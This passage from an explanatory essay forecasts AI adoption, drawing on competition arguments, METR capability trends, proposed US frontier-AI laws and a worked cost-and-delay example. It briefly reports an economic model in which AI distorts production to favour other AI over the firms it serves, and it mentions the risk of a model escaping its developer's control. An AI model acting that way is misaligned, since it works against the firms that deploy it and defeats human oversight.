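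Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to overcome reluctance to adopt AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that rivalry among companies and armed forces will produce AI agents that take over human roles, and that it may weaken safety measures. A firm that refuses to use these agents loses business to competitors that use them. An article in TIME adds that once AI is built into systems such as power grids, people may be unwilling to accept the consequences of turning it off.

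The history of earlier machines only partly supports Hendrycks's argument that competition drives adoption. Fear of rivals pushed Britain's savings banks to buy cash machines. But American banks adopted them sooner where a few banks held most of the market, the opposite of what his argument would suggest. Competition also stops pushing firms to automate when a refusal to allow the machines applies to every competitor, as at New Jersey's petrol stations and the East Coast ports.

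*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticised Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments where a formal model would help. Ely and Szentes (2024) supplied a formal model in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, profit-maximising firms use AI for production, and AI also helps to produce and promote more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can then displace machines that serve the firm efficiently. How well competition prevents this depends heavily on how transparent the AI is. If Ely and Szentes are right, the spread of AI would not be good evidence that it saves its buyers money.

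The table gives what each forecast assumes, partly by inference:

| Forecast | Cost | Acceptance | Complementary change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not the main obstacle | Caution and regulation slow high-stakes uses | Slow, perhaps decades |
| AI Futures Project | Laboratories and governments will pay | Laboratories need little permission | Small inside a laboratory |
| Epoch AI | Drives investment and so the pace | Absent unless the user adds a policy | An adjustment cost |
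| Hendrycks | Rivals' savings force others to follow | Competition wears it down | Firms that delay it lose business |

### Is AI different from earlier machines?

People who expect fast deployment often point out that AI lacks the features that slowed older machines.

AI is distributed as software, so a new model can go on sale everywhere on the same day. That should remove the kind of delay that hybrid corn faced because it had to be bred separately for each region, although radiology tools still need testing in each new hospital. Automating physical work also still requires a machine for each deployment. Waymo, for example, can copy its software for free but has to buy every car.

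AI also needs little capital per user, so David's threshold and Mansfield's finding that large investments slow adoption would matter less. The Census figures for the smallest firms fit this. But a small firm still has to pay for testing, insurance and staff training, and a cheaper subscription doesn't reduce those costs.

Individuals often adopt AI before their employers do, which makes the telephone exchange a weaker guide, since only the phone company could automate it. But an Iowa farmer who adopted hybrid corn kept the profit, while an employee who finishes early may keep the spare time and not mention it. The employer can't cut spare hours it doesn't know about, so adoption by individuals probably speeds up the use of AI much more than it speeds up job displacement.

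The strongest evidence is about how fast AI improves. One measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that time horizons double about every four months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months and finds that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Driverless cars took years to become reliable enough, so they would be a poor guide to AI that improves at this pace.

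Half the time is not enough for work that nobody checks. Suppose a model with a 27-hour horizon fails at a constant rate per hour, which is a simplification. Its chance of completing a task of h hours is then:

2^(−h/27)

The AI system would complete 81% of eight-hour tasks, but would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Reaching 99% on eight-hour tasks would take about four more doublings of task length, or about sixteen months at the present pace. That is fast compared with driverless cars, but this estimate covers only software-like tasks that resemble METR's tests.

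Some mistakes also appear only once a system is in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another. Fast improvement can also cause delays, because each new version may need to be checked again. If a hospital takes a year to approve a model and its maker replaces the model every four months, the hospital will always be about three versions behind.

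The most consequential claim, if true, is that AI can do the work of integrating itself into firms. Integration work slowed the adoption of electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges for years. An AI agent that could rewrite a firm's software and procedures might shorten it to weeks. The AI Futures Project argues that fitting AI into a job is already nearly trivial, since a lawyer can consult it the way they would consult a paralegal.

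Consulting an assistant is much easier than reorganising a firm around one. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report of a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review it all. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests the opposite. But an AI laboratory may be the easiest place to change how people work, since its staff understand the software and can rewrite their own review rules, so its experience may not apply to a bank or a town council.

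### Stopping a model at the source

Rhode Island's law restricts the shops that use self-checkouts, not the manufacturers. A rule on the maker of an AI model could keep the model from every user at once. Makers of medical software and cars without steering wheels already face such rules, but few makers of other machines in the historical record did.

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI that concern transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress is considering stronger measures. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three later proposals, none of which is law as of early December 2026:

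| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

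The SAFE AI Act matters most for the AI Futures Project's forecast, because it would also cover models that a company uses only internally. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the date when the group expects the superhuman researcher to arrive. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes this power as meant for serious and immediate danger.

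Emergency powers to block AI models would rarely affect everyday deployment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so job losses alone would not qualify. Requiring approval before every release, as in the MONITOR Act, could delay ordinary uses as well as dangerous ones.

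It is also hard to define which models a law should cover. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Act would not have applied to a rival that trained only models below that threshold.

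More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring AI's ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

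Hendrycks's argument suggests that such promises will fail if each laboratory fears the others will break them. An agreement that covered every laboratory would remove that fear, but American law would not bind Chinese developers, so buyers might still be able to turn to them. The AI Futures Project makes its November dates conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, which amounts to assuming that none of these proposals takes effect in time.

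### A forecast in four stages

A forecaster can make such assumptions explicit by giving each obstacle its own duration. Suppose a structural engineer costs her firm $75 an hour. She spends two hours estimating the materials for a floor and two hours checking that its beams will carry the load. An AI model could do either task for $10, saving the firm $140 each time. The law requires a licensed engineer to sign the load check, but anyone may prepare the estimate. The durations below are invented and start in January 2027.

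| Stage | Materials estimate | Load check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable enough to work unchecked | 12 months | 12 months |
| Cheaper than the engineer | 3 months | 3 months |
| Permitted by law and insurers | none | 48 months |
| Work reorganised | 18 months | 18 months |
| Total | 33 months | 81 months |
| Date | October 2029 | October 2033 |

Halving the time it takes to reorganise the work would bring the estimate forward by nine months, more than halving any other stage would. For the load check, halving the wait for permission would bring the estimate forward by 24 months. Halving the time it takes the price to fall would bring either estimate forward by six weeks.

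If AI is different, and reliability and reorganisation take three months each, both tasks take 24 months less. The estimate takes nine months instead of 33, and the load check takes 57 instead of 81. The load check then takes more than six times as long as the estimate, up from about two and a half times, so a forecaster who ignores the licence makes a proportionally larger mistake.

The stages can also overlap. If the firm reorganises its work while it waits for permission, the load check takes 63 months, and reorganising faster no longer changes the date. Few firms would pay to reorganise without expecting the law to change. The wait for permission is also the stage most likely never to end. If there is a one-in-three chance that the legislature never acts, the forecaster can't put the chance of full automation above two in three by any year, however distant.

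A hold on releasing new models would work differently from the licence. If both tasks needed a model that the government held back for a year, both would be delayed by 12 months, lengthening the wait by 36% for the estimate and 15% for the load check. If an older model could do the work, the hold would have no effect.

The firm may be able to get most of the saving without a change in the law. If the engineer reviewed and signed the AI's load check in 15 minutes, her time would cost $18.75 and the firm would save about $121 of the possible $140. A careful review might take an hour, which would cut the saving to $65, and experience with mammogram software suggests that hurried reviewers miss what the software misses. But if 15 minutes were enough, changing the law would save the firm only another $18.75 a check, so it would have little reason to lobby for the change.
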